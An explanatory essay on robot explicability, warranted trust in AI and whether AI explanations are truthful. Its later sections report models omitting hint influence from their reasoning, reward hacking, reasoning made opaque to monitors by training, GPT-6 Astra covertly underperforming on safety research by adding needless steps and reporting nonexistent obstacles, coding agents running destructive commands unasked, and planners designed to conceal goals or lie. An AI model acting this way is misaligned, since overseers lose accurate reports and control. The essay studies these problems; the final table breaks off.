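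The score also depends on how confident she was to begin with. Someone who started out 99% sure that the robot was making an ordinary delivery would still be 91% sure after one trip through the garden. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) point out the role of these prior beliefs in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*. A high score may therefore reflect the observer's initial trust more than the robot's behavior.

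The catch-all also changes legibility. The usual score, which *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) still uses for robots in teams, is the probability that the observer assigns to the robot's true goal out of a fixed list of goals. The garden path is perfectly legible by that standard because it rules out the copy room. Suppose that the observer's initial 90% was split equally between the two rooms, and that the garden path has a likelihood of 0.1 on a kitchen delivery and 0 on a copy-room delivery. She gives the kitchen a probability of 0.47 after the garden path, and would have given it the same probability, to two decimal places, after the main corridor. The detour ruled out the copy room, but the probability that the copy room lost went to the catch-all instead of the kitchen.

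Sreedharan and his co-authors conclude that inexplicable plans are also illegible, because the probability of the true goal is part of the total probability of the ordinary hypotheses and can't be high when that total is low. An inexplicable plan can still be predictable. Its predictability score is the probability that the observer gives to the steps the robot will take next, and she may be able to foresee those even if she has no idea what the robot is doing.

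### Testing the account on people

Sreedharan and his co-authors tested three consequences of their account on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Participants looked at maps of a robot in an office and, in the first two studies, rated how much its route surprised them.

The first consequence is that a detour should seem stranger when the robot has passed over more good alternatives. Each participant saw two nearly identical maps, one of which allowed more routes close to the expected straight line. On average, the 22 people who passed a comprehension check rated the detour 8.2 out of 10 for surprise on that map and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04). This agrees with the prediction, but the difference and the sample are both small.

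The account also implies that behaviour that fits two ordinary errands and behaviour that fits only one should be equally surprising. One group saw a robot whose first steps could lead to either the coffee or the mail, and another saw a robot whose first steps could lead only to the coffee. Their average ratings on a seven-point scale were 2.2 and 1.9 (p = 0.4). With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, so this is weak evidence that there is none.

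The last study has the clearest result. The researchers told participants that the robot might be fetching coffee, fetching mail or doing something else, and added a plant and a rubbish bin to the maps. One group saw a roundabout path that made the mail unreachable, which counts as strong evidence for coffee under the older definition. Of the 30 people whose answers counted, 27 thought the robot was fetching neither. When another group saw a more natural path to the coffee, 28 out of 31 guessed correctly.

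People clearly consider goals beyond those on a designer's list, but the participants may not have suspected a fault. Each path pointed toward an unrelated object, such as the bin, so some participants may have thought the robot had a sensible reason to go there.

### Acting as expected, or explaining

A robot whose best plan would surprise people can either do what they expect or change their expectations. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues developed the second approach in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), in which the robot explains itself by correcting the observer's model.

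Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the balance problem expects only three steps and thinks the tuck is pointless. The robot could correct her model with one fact, that moving requires a tucked arm. In her corrected model, no plan is shorter than the robot's four steps, so the plan no longer needs explaining.

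A computer can find such corrections by search. It starts from the person's model and changes one item at a time to match the robot's model, until the robot's plan is the best one available. The smallest set of changes that achieves this is called a minimally complete explanation. Listing every difference between the two models would also work, but the list could be very long. Listing only the differences that concern actions in the plan is easy, but may leave out a difference needed to show why the plan is best.

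The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose she later finds out that Fetch must also crouch before it moves, but not that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. In her model, the robot's plan now fails because it contains no separate crouching step. To prevent this, Chakraborti and his co-authors also define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever other differences she discovers.

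Both remedies have drawbacks. A robot that acts as expected may have to use a slower plan, and sometimes no expected plan is possible. Fetch, for example, can't safely skip the tuck even if an onlooker doesn't expect it. Explaining lets the robot keep its best plan but takes up the person's time and attention. The method also assumes that the robot already has her model and that she can work out the best plan as well as the robot can.

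Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the planner combine explicable behavior with explanation. Suppose a search robot's expected route takes ten minutes and needs no explanation. The fastest route takes six minutes, but the robot must correct three of the person's beliefs to explain it, at a minute each. A third route takes seven minutes and needs one correction. The third is best, at eight minutes in total, against nine for the fastest and ten for the expected one. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, call this balanced planning. They also describe redesigning the robot's surroundings so that the expected plan is a good one, which saves some of the time lost to slower routes and explanations.

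Making behaviour more legible can also reduce performance, as Persiani and Hellström (2026) found in *The Mirror Agent Model*. They trained software agents to travel through tunnels with patches of different colours. Each agent earned rewards for walking on its own colour and had to avoid obstacles. They then made the agents favour moves that would help an observer tell which colour each agent was after. At the strongest setting, the legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but the share of tunnels completed without a collision fell from 99% to 87%. In this experiment, a moderate setting achieved most of the improvement, with a score of 0.48 and 95% of tunnels completed.

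An agent can also state its plan instead of acting it out. In an earlier user study by Persiani and Hellström, a robot told people some of its planned actions, starting with the most informative. These people guessed its goal much faster than people who heard the actions in forward or reverse order. On average, the most informative actions were those that directly achieved part of the goal.

Fetch's correction comes close to what Baum and colleagues ask of an explanation, because the need for a tucked arm did shape the plan. But the correction shows only that the plan is a good way to reach the goal. Someone who objects to the goal itself, or wants to know who will pay if the robot falls on her, needs a different answer.

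### The same methods can mislead

A planner that can calculate what an observer will believe can also choose what to hide from her. Chakraborti and his co-authors show that reversing the condition for legibility gives a condition for concealment, under which the agent's actions fit as many goals as possible instead of as few. In the office, a robot could hide its destination by taking the main corridor. It could even start in a direction that makes the wrong room seem more likely.

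A robot can deceive people even when it acts as they expect. If visitors to a hospital believe its robot can't use the stairs, and the robot always takes the lift so as not to startle them, its behaviour is explicable but reinforces a false belief. Sreedharan and his co-authors suggest that one might regard such cases as white lies told to make the interaction easier. They also propose a stricter rule, under which the robot picks, from the plans that are best by its own model, the one that people would find least surprising. They describe this as lying only by omission.

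Explanations are just as easy to misuse. The robot's search for corrections to a person's model produces true statements only because its designers allow no change that conflicts with the robot's own model. Without that restriction, the robot could also make its plan look like the best one by falsely saying that a corridor is blocked. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* discusses how to generate such lies, including ones meant to help a human-robot team.

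The observer can't tell by watching whether her impression of the robot is true, because a false one may feel the same to her. High explicability scores are therefore no evidence that the robot deserves trust. If she relies on it because it carefully matches her mistaken beliefs, her trust is not warranted.

### Language-model agents

These definitions come from work on robots and planning software, but many of today's agents run on large language models. Researchers have combined the two mostly by using language models to help robots understand people.

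In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) asked whether a robot could check its plans with a language model before acting. They wrote 20 short scenarios and asked GPT-4 whether a human observer would find the robot's behaviour explicable, legible, predictable or deliberately obscure. GPT-4's answers were close to those of 100 human participants. The researchers then added a sentence saying that the observer couldn't see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 got only one of the 20 scenarios right. In a similar test with a blurred video of a real robot, 75% of people answered correctly.

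Much stronger models have replaced the 2023 version of GPT-4, so its failures are weak evidence of what models can do now. It still makes sense to run the test before using a model in place of a human observer.

Language models may also help with one of the main weaknesses of explanation by correction, which is that it assumes the robot knows what the person believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a system in which a language model predicts, from a user's question, how the user's picture of the situation differs from the robot's. In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025), either the person or the robot may be mistaken, so corrections go both ways. If a user says that the cup is in the dishwasher, for instance, the robot may need to update its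 model.

Studies of language-model agents have found plenty of surprising behaviour, but they measure it differently. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) lists a mismatch between agents' behaviour and users' mental models as the first barrier that newcomers met. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. In about 10% of the 16,118 episodes of misalignment it identifies, the agent did more than the developer had asked for. Some agents ran destructive commands without permission. These figures count behaviour that developers did not want, but they may still have expected it. For example, a developer who has often seen an agent overstep may be annoyed but not surprised when it happens again.

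None of these studies applies the planning scores to language-model agents, though researchers could estimate some of them. The Bayesian measure of explicability depends on the observer's beliefs, so researchers could show people the first few steps of a task and ask what they thought the agent was doing, with "something I can't make sense of" as one of the options. Explanation by correction would be harder to transfer. Fetch's planner has an explicit list of what each action requires, which a computer can compare with the person's model item by item. A language model has no such list to check its explanation against.

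The vocabulary is also changing again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of "legibility" for AI agents, by which it means presenting an agent's planning logic, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms that users and affected people can understand. This is much closer to the intelligibility half of explicability than to legibility in planning research, where a robot's route reveals its destination. A coding agent whose steps all made its goal obvious would be legible to a planning researcher, but it would not satisfy the principle if nobody could understand why it chose those steps.

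## Can trust in an AI rest on its record without explanations?

A robot can win people's trust by matching their mistaken beliefs, and a lending system can win it with a well-designed screen. Such trust would survive even if the system got worse, so it fails the test for warranted trust in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021).

They define trust relative to a contract, which is a particular thing people count on a system to do, such as predicting who will repay or ignoring applicants' race. A system is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system if she believes it is trustworthy and accepts a risk by relying on it, as a loan officer does when a wrong score could lead to a default. Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the system's ability to keep the contract could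 change how much she trusts it. Herzig's logic can't express this causal link.

Trust can be unwarranted even when the system is good. Firms with large budgets tend to produce both attractive interfaces and accurate models. An officer who trusts an accurate model because of its interface will come to no harm, but would trust an inaccurate one with the same interface just as much. To detect unwarranted trust, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. The more closely their trust follows the model's quality, the more of it is warranted.

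### Seeing the reasoning or seeing the results

Intrinsic trust, one of two kinds of warranted trust, comes from seeing that a system reasons well. The user must understand how the system actually reached its output, and that process must match her own idea of good reasoning. A layperson gains no intrinsic trust from a small medical decision tree, even if she can read it easily, because she doesn't know what a good one would look like. But a user's standard can be modest. She might only want to know that a text classifier ignores the number of commas.

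Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Nobody needs access to the system's workings for this, but the test has to be trustworthy as well as the system. Jacovi and colleagues list three kinds of evidence: the opinion of experts, results from actual use, and sets of test cases with known answers. Data from use or from test sets can support trust only on three assumptions:

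- The cases have correct answers and resemble those the system will meet.
- Conditions don't change much over time.
- The measure captures the contract. This is difficult for fairness, which has several formal measures that no system can satisfy all at once.

An explanation can still make a system more useful. Suppose a credit model is right only half the time, but an explanation shows that it does well on one group of applicants and badly on the rest. An officer could then rely on it for the first group. In this case, the officer could have learned the same thing from separate test results for each group.

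### Testing an opaque program against an expectation

*Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system* (D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero, 2022) turns extrinsic trust into a rule of proof. It presents a calculus for programs whose outputs vary by chance. The calculus is "typed" because each statement labels a program with the kind of output it produced. In natural deduction, every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so others can check the verdict on a program's trustworthiness line by line.

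In simplified form, the rule for trust has three premises:

- Output α should occur with probability a.
- In n runs of program u, output α occurred with frequency f.
- |a − f| ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) is the largest acceptable gap for n runs.

The conclusion is Trust(uₙ : α), meaning that the program's record on α over n runs is trustworthy. If the gap is larger than ε(n), a second rule gives the opposite conclusion. The calculus requires the expected probabilities to be stated openly, but it requires no transparency about the program, whose actual probabilities can be completely unknown.

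D'Asaro and colleagues use an unfamiliar die as their main example. A fair die lands on five with a probability of 1/6, or about 0.17. They set the threshold for trust with a 95% confidence interval, a range of probabilities that fit the observed throws reasonably well, and trust the die if 0.17 lies inside it.

| Record | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 fives in 10 throws | 0.19 to 0.81 | Distrust |
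| 8 fives in 30 throws | 0.12 to 0.46 | Trust |

The second record includes the first. After 20 more throws with only three fives, the die passes.

They apply the same rule to closed-source software that shortlists job applicants, expecting the shortlist to reflect the share of women in the population. If that share is half, a shortlist with three women out of ten passes, while one with seven out of 30 fails. If the expected share is 70%, three out of ten fails too. The calculus can't settle which expectation is right, so someone has to decide whether a shortlist should mirror the population, the applicants or the people who are qualified, and justify that choice by argument.

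The verdict "trust" means only that the test found no significant discrepancy. By the same method, a die thrown once and landing on five gets an interval from 0.025 to 1 and passes. An almost untested program therefore passes very easily. More runs solve this problem, since D'Asaro and colleagues prove that the observed frequency approaches the program's true probability as the number of runs grows. The proof assumes that this probability stays the same from run to run.

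### Two reactions to the same mistake

A good record doesn't oblige anyone to accept a particular output. In *Prior to Trust*, a workshop paper, Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2024) imagine a program that identifies wolves and has passed its tests. It labels two photographs as wolves, but the second shows a Siberian husky. A person who knows little about dogs accepts both labels, while an expert dog trainer rejects the second.

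They explain the difference by distinguishing two senses of trust. In the first, a person trusts a system if she has evidence that it behaves as she expects. Both people trust the program in this sense, because one mistake hardly affects its record. The second sense also requires the output to be compatible with what she already believes, and the trainer does not trust the program in this sense.

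Petrolo and colleagues call the first sense frequentist, after the school of statistics that treats probability as frequency over many trials. The second is Bayesian, because it starts from a person's prior beliefs. Suppose the program labels 95% of wolves and 5% of other animals as wolves. Someone who thought the animal was equally likely to be a wolf or a husky should be 95% confident that it is a wolf after seeing the label "wolf". A trainer who looked at the photograph and put the chance of a wolf at 1% should be only 16% confident after seeing the same label.

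The trainer can reject the label without an explanation because she can check the photograph herself. An officer who receives a refusal from a lending system has less information to judge it by. The second definition also treats compatibility as all or nothing, so a surprising output fails even if it is correct. Some commentators, for example, wrongly thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, so they didn't trust it in this sense.

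### Is reliability enough?

Computational reliabilism is the view that a reliable method justifies belief in its results, even if nobody can follow how it reached them. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed it for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied it to medical AI. As Ferrario and Loi (2022) present the view in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, the justification comes from outside the algorithm, from indicators that it yields correct results most of the time. For instance, a doctor could compare the system's diagnoses with the ones she would have made without it.

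Durán and Jongsma accept that the indicators developed for simulations need adapting to machine learning. They write that more transparency isn't always necessary, but also that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. Ferrario and Loi think the first claim fits the theory better, and they seem to be right. If reliability justifies belief and people can test for it from outside, they don't need to look inside the system.

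Trust in an AI can plausibly rest on its record alone if the system keeps doing the same job under stable conditions and its mistakes come to light. Many systems don't meet these requirements. For example, a bank's lending record doesn't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Even a complete record can be misleading.

An AI system's past record may not reflect its current performance if conditions change. Suppose a bank expects 5% of its borrowers to default, and 50 of the first 1,000 do. Interest rates then rise, and 10 of the next 50 borrowers default. The new cases alone would clearly fail D'Asaro and colleagues' test, but combined with the old record they bring the overall rate to only 5.7%, and the system still passes. The bank can avoid this mistake by testing recent cases separately, but it still has to wait for people to default before it can detect the change.

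Tests can miss rare harms. A system that causes serious harm in one of every 1,000 decisions, on average, has a 37% chance of causing none in 1,000 trials.

The best argument for wanting explanations as well as a good record is that a system can be right for bad reasons. The pneumonia model that counted asthma as lowering the risk of death would have done well on the hospitals' own records. A doctor who saw what it had learned could have predicted its failure before any hospital used it to decide whom to admit.

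### Whose trust does an explanation increase?

Ferrario and Loi agree with much of reliabilism but give explanations a role in it. They define trusting something as relying on it with little or no monitoring. On their account, an explanation fosters trust only if it supports a justified and warranted belief that the system is trustworthy, and that belief leads the person to monitor the system less.

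They describe four doctors who use the same diagnostic system. The first rarely checks it, having used it many times, learned its typical errors and discussed its design with the engineers. This is trust in the full sense. The second also rarely checks it, but because colleagues praised it or it is easy to use, so the trust is unwarranted. The third believes the system is useful but still looks for errors. The fourth is new to the job, has no opinion of the system yet and checks everything.

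Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can turn the fourth doctor into the first. Tests establish how reliable a system is, and an explanation of one output adds little to them. Someone who studies explanations to decide which outputs to accept is monitoring the system, which is the opposite of trusting it. Engineers may use explanations to find and remove bugs, but the reason to rely on the improved model is then its test results. It would be a mistake to prefer an explainable model with a few tests to an opaque one that has succeeded in many more varied cases.

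The answer changes when a patient trusts a doctor and an AI system working together, a pair Ferrario and Loi call the AI-user dyad. In their example, a dermatologist and a system disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The system is more accurate on average than doctors with this dermatologist's experience, so overruling it is risky. The dermatologist asks for an explanation, which shows that the parts of the image that influenced the system most are far from the lesion. The dermatologist concludes that the system has probably gone wrong and keeps the original diagnosis. By catching errors like this, a doctor who doesn't trust the system completely makes the pair more reliable than the system alone, so the patient can trust the pair more.

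A loan applicant, for example, has good reason to care whether the loan officer would notice if the software had misread her file, and little reason to care about the officer's trust in the software.

Whether explanations make a doctor and an AI system more reliable as a pair is an empirical question, as Ferrario and Loi say. A doctor who overrules the system whenever it highlights the wrong part of an image will sometimes discard a correct diagnosis. Ferrario and Loi suggest that explainability can substitute for evidence about the pair, because test data on doctors working with AI is scarce and hospitals are unlikely to show it to patients. It is a poor substitute if doctors misread or ignore the explanations. Where researchers can test the pair directly, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial, the results are better evidence of its reliability than the existence of an explanation.

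### Feeling trust and having reason for it

To measure how closely explainability and trust are correlated, Atf and Lewis (2025) searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 and analysed 90 of the 1,305 they found. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* reports an average correlation of about 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.17 to 0.22. The paper calls this "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the results. "Weak" is more accurate, because a correlation of 0.2 means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

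The studies' results also vary more than chance would explain. Atf and Lewis attribute about 78% of the variation to real differences between studies (I² = 78%). Their estimate of the spread (τ² = 0.009) suggests that the true correlation ranges from nearly zero in some settings to almost 0.4 in others. The average is therefore a poor guide to what explanations would do at a particular bank. Most of the studies concerned systems other than generative AI, so the result may not carry over to chatbots.

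A larger problem is that most of these studies measured how much trust people felt. Sixty used surveys or questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. A person's answer on a questionnaire can't show whether the system deserved trust. A good explanation of a bad system should lower trust, so a high correlation could be a warning sign. Atf and Lewis quote a similar point from Rudin and colleagues, who write that interpretable models may create distrust and simply let users decide whether to trust them. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust, despite understanding some of the mathematics.

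Studies of over-reliance (accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong) come closer to measuring unwarranted trust. The evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance is mixed. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that explanations alone don't reduce it and can increase it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that, in research on language models, explanations also tend to increase reliance, while telling people how uncertain a model is can reduce it. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work in which explanations helped people use AI more efficiently, and suggests that explaining why a model is uncertain may help by drawing attention to inconsistencies in its output.

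Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this last idea in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 people eight claims each from fact-checking websites, along with a language model's verdict on whether each claim was true and the model's level of certainty. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Everyone could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or ask for more research.

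Participants overwhelmingly rated the documents as the most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they had an explanation. People who saw explanations used the documents less often, but went back to them when an explanation seemed weak or flawed. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, and those who trusted it less tended to use the documents.

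The experiment suggests that an explanation helps most when people can compare it with something else. It probably overstates how often they will do so, because the documents were short and one click away, and the researchers had corrected some explanations to make sure they worked as intended. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, a language model listed its sources as links, and participants opened at least one only 22–28% of the time. They still relied less on wrong answers, perhaps because the source names were themselves evidence. For the refused applicant, the equivalent of the documents would be her own file.

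### When explaining takes too long

Some researchers argue that people will have to trust AI without explanations, however good explanation methods become. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model an explanation as a search. The explainer's knowledge is a network of concepts, including the one to be explained. The listener knows some of the others, but the explainer doesn't know which, so the explainer tries them one at a time. When the explainer finds one the listener knows, the explainer can build a path from it to the new concept, and the explanation succeeds.

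If the explainer has N concepts and the listener shares K of them, the expected number of attempts is N/(K + 1). With 300 concepts, that is about 27 attempts if they share ten and 100 if they share two.

Each attempt also takes time, so the two may reasonably give up. Suppose they start out thinking that every possible amount of shared knowledge is equally likely. The first attempt then has a 50% chance of success. If it fails, they should conclude that they probably have less in common than they thought, and the chance of success falls to about a third for the second attempt and a quarter for the third. If the time spent on each attempt is worth 30% as much as a successful explanation, it makes sense to stop after two failures, even though a shared concept may exist. People who start out confident that they have a certain amount in common should persist for longer.

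Truong and colleagues mostly make assumptions that favour explanation. The explainer and the listener are honest and want the explanation to succeed, they communicate perfectly, and the listener accepts any chain of connections, however long. Every concept in the explainer's network also connects directly to every other. Real knowledge has fewer connections, which would make the search harder.

One of the model's assumptions overstates the difficulty of explaining. The explainer has to guess what the listener knows, because the listener can't tell her. A refused loan applicant can tell the officer that she understands interest rates but not credit scores, which would considerably shorten the search for an explanation. A bank can also prepare and test its explanations in advance and spread the cost over thousands of applicants. The model shows that giving up on an explanation can be rational,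 but not that this will happen often enough to make trust "inevitable".

Where explanation fails, Truong and colleagues recommend that an AI build a verifiable record in a particular field, as calculators have. They regard trust as an inferior substitute for explanation, because someone who accepts a result without understanding it can't adapt it or pass it on properly. They also worry that people will trust fluent but false explanations from language models and so ask for fewer real ones.

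### Right answers that nobody can prove

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical proof of a more radical limit, called the consistent reasoning paradox. An AI reasons consistently if it answers a question correctly in any equivalent wording. For certain collections of simple problems, some AI is always right if it receives each problem in one fixed wording, but any AI that accepts every equivalent wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory.

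In one example, a patient named Jen needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver the drug at rates a₁ and a₂ per second. The total treatment time should be as short as possible. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, the answer is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds.

The difficulty is that the question can give each rate as a computer program that produces the number to any precision requested. If the first million digits of both rates agree, the AI can't tell whether the rates are equal or differ further on. An AI that always answers must stop checking at some point. Someone who has its code can then write programs that run a copy of the AI, see which treatment it picks, and make a later digit differ so that the other treatment is faster.

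Sometimes an AI will give a correct answer that no AI can explain. For example, if the two rates are equal, using only the first treatment is as good as any other choice. But for some pairs of programs, no AI can prove that the rates are equal.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that an AI can avoid wrong answers to these problems if it is allowed to say "I don't know". It works for a set time, then either gives a correct answer with a correct explanation or gives up. Given enough time, it will find the answer if the rates differ, but it always gives up if they are equal.

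These results depend on strong assumptions. The AI must be a computer program that accepts questions of any length, including questions that describe numbers by programs. "Trustworthy" means never wrong, which is a far stricter standard than reliability, and an "explanation" is a mathematical proof that the answer is correct. Such a proof gives a normative reason for the answer, whereas an applicant who asks why the bank refused her wants to know what led to the refusal. Her form also states her income and debts in ordinary figures rather than as programs, so a computer can easily compare them.

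The option to give up is still useful in lending, where a system can pass doubtful applications to an officer. But the system can't wait for a proof, as the AI in the theorem does, because no computation can prove that an applicant will repay. The bank has to choose how much doubt should send an application to an officer, and it needs the system's record to tell whether it chose well.

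## Can today's AI systems say truthfully why they acted?

A bank that wants to know why its lending system refused a loan can fit a simpler model to the system's decisions, ask the system (if it is a language model), or trace the computation inside it. Any of these methods can produce an answer that is plausible but false, so the bank also needs a way to check the answer.

### Fitting a simpler model afterwards

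LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, does not need access to a system's inner workings. To explain one refusal, it makes many altered copies of the applicant's form and records the system's decision on each. It then fits a linear model to those decisions, with copies closer to the original counting more. The linear model's weights are the explanation, and might show that her debts counted heavily against her and her income slightly in her favour.

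Babic and colleagues object that these weights apply to only one person. LIME would give different weights for Steve, a refused applicant, and Stacey, another applicant, because a straight line can match a curve at one point but not everywhere.

This can lead to bad advice. Suppose an opaque model estimates the risk of default by squaring the share of income spent on debt payments, and the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%. An applicant who spends 50% of her income on debt payments has a risk of 25%. Near 50%, each percentage point of income spent on debt payments adds about one point of risk, so a line fitted there puts the bank's limit at 45% of income, which is close enough to the real limit of 44.7%.

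Another applicant spends 90% of his income on debt payments, so his risk is 81%. The curve is steeper there, and risk rises about 1.8 points for each point of debt payments. A line fitted near his form implies that he would get the loan if he cut his payments to 56% of his income. But his risk would then still be 31%, and the bank would refuse him again. The bank could have caught this mistake by running his form through the system with the lower figure before it wrote to him.

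SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides the credit for a result among the inputs. It uses Shapley values, which come from the mathematics of cooperation. Babic and colleagues illustrate them with two people who share a taxi. Alice has a better customer rating than Bob, so the fare depends on who calls the car:

| Who calls first | Alice adds | Bob adds | Total fare |
|---|---|---|---|
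| Alice | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Bob | $5 | $15 | $20 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | $7.50 | $12.50 | $20 |

Each passenger's fair share is the average amount that person adds to the fare across every order in which the two could join. Both pay less than they would alone.

In a lending system, the inputs are the passengers, and the fare is the difference between this applicant's result and the average result. An input joins the ride when the calculation fixes it at the applicant's value. Until then, it varies as it does among other applicants.

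The earlier example of rules F and H shows what this adds. Without a guarantor, an applicant needs a steady income and no large debts under F, but only no large debts under H. If every combination of features is equally common, the refused applicant's features contribute this much to the chance of refusal, in percentage points:

| | Rule F | Rule H |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of refusal | 37.5 | 25 |
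| No guarantor | +41.7 | +37.5 |
| Large debts | +29.2 | +37.5 |
| Steady income | −8.3 | 0 |
| Her chance of refusal | 100 | 100 |

The Shapley values show that income matters under F and not under H, whereas her sufficient reason is the same under both rules. But the −8.3 is an average over situations that mostly aren't hers, so she could easily misread it. It looks as if her steady income helped her a little, when F would have refused her whatever her income was.

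The number of combinations to calculate also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs produce more than a million, so SHAP usually has to estimate the values. The values also depend on which applicants the bank uses for comparison, and two honest analysts could choose different ones.

Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP each offer only one way of adding up the features to reach an already known result, and that neither exposes the model's internal structure. That description is fair, and it means neither method fully explains a decision. Both still provide evidence about which inputs affected the decision, and anyone who can resubmit forms can test that evidence.

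### What a language model writes about itself

People can ask a large language model why it gave an answer. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought looks more promising than an account written afterwards, because the model can use the text to work out its answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

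In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint was presented as information from unauthorised access to a system, the figures were 41% and 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

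In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Models can also rationalise without planted hints. A model asked in separate conversations whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X may answer yes both times and argue for each answer. This was much rarer, ranging from 13% for the small GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning among models available in 2025.

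Training can make models more likely to disclose what influenced their answers. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, first taught a model to acknowledge when a cue in the question had influenced it. They then trained it on tasks that rewarded it for following other cues to wrong answers. Afterwards, 6% of its responses exploited a cue without acknowledging it, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first step. A bank would find it harder to tell whether such training had worked because, unlike the researchers, who had planted the cues themselves, it doesn't know in advance which irrelevant detail of a form might sway its system.

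### When training penalises honesty

Training can also make a model's stated reasoning less truthful. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning reveals a shortcut, it may learn to stop taking shortcuts, or it may keep taking them and stop mentioning them.

Google met this problem while developing its Gemini models. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

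If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was responsible. But this is only one small run, and at the end the model still disclosed nearly two thirds of the shortcuts in its reasoning.

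Google says it avoids training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, according to a passage that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That precaution may not be enough, because training on a model's final output can also change its reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025) describes small-scale experiments in which researchers penalised a model only for what it wrote in its final output. When they penalised it for admitting there that it had cheated, the admission disappeared from the reasoning as well. A bank that trained its system to write inoffensive refusal letters could likewise lose the honest reasoning behind them, even if it never trained on the reasoning itself.

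### A model that did worse work without saying so

The reports a model gives users about its work can also be false. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes how GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary prerequisites to the safety research of OpenAI's own researchers, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most sessions where this happened, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the report at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

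OpenAI then ran a controlled test, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026). The researchers prepared pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one task looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the safety version and about 16% for the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

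To see whether the reasoning accounted for the difference, OpenAI removed more and more runs from the comparison:

| Runs left in the comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
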